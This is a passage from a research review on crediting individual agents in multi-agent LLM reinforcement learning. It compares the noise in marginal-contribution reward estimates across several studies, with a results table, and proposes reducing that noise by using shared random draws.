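*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) provides a way to compare these results. The baseline lemma implies that subtracting a counterfactual reward can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong split this noise into three parts: one that no baseline removes, one that depends on how far the baseline is from the best one, and the noise in the estimate itself.

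In teams where every agent answers a math problem and a router picks one answer to be scored, an agent's exact contribution was 0.26 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training. An estimate of that contribution was 1.90 times as noisy as the shared reward at that stage and 15.4 times as noisy by the end of training. A better estimate was 0.73 times as noisy, but GRPO's division by the group's spread raised this to 1.92. Crediting agents for their own contributions can therefore help or harm, depending on how the learner estimates and rescales the credit.

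Team size matters too. Training with individual contributions was no better than training with the shared reward for three agents, but for nine agents it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and tolerated twice the learning rate. The nine-agent test also used a router that picked at random, which made contributions easier to estimate, so team size may not explain the whole difference.

| Test | Agents | Source of the counterfactual | Result against a shared reward |
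|---|---|---|---|
| COSAC, one-step game | 2 to 10 | Fitted reward model | Worse with 2, about equal with 4, better from 6 |
| C3, math | 2 | Replaced message, with four replays per plan | Better on MATH500, equal on GSM8K |
| CCPO, math | 2 | One solo answer per run | Mixed |
| Radiology | 4 | One rewritten report per region | Worse |
| Ben-Gal and Tong, math | 3 and 9 | Estimated reward without the agent | No better with 3, better with 9 |

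Team size cannot explain why CCPO did better than the radiology version, because the radiology team was larger. The team sizes do suggest that neither team was large enough for individual credit to have a big advantage. Task length does not explain the difference either, because both teams have only two stages and one final score. C3's ten-agent chain also shows that a longer task can make credit harder to measure.

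Noise in the counterfactual is the most plausible difference. C3 averages several replays and COSAC pools a batch of runs, while the radiology version compares one report with another. CCPO also relies on a single extra answer and reports gains, but they are small enough to be due to chance, so the two studies may not disagree.

Baba and colleagues could test this explanation by averaging several rewritten reports for each region. They could also generate both reports with the same random draws, so that luck common to both cancels out. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this idea to credit assignment for language models. Moghaddasi's wildfire replays also kept the random events the same, and individual credit clearly beat a shared reward in them.
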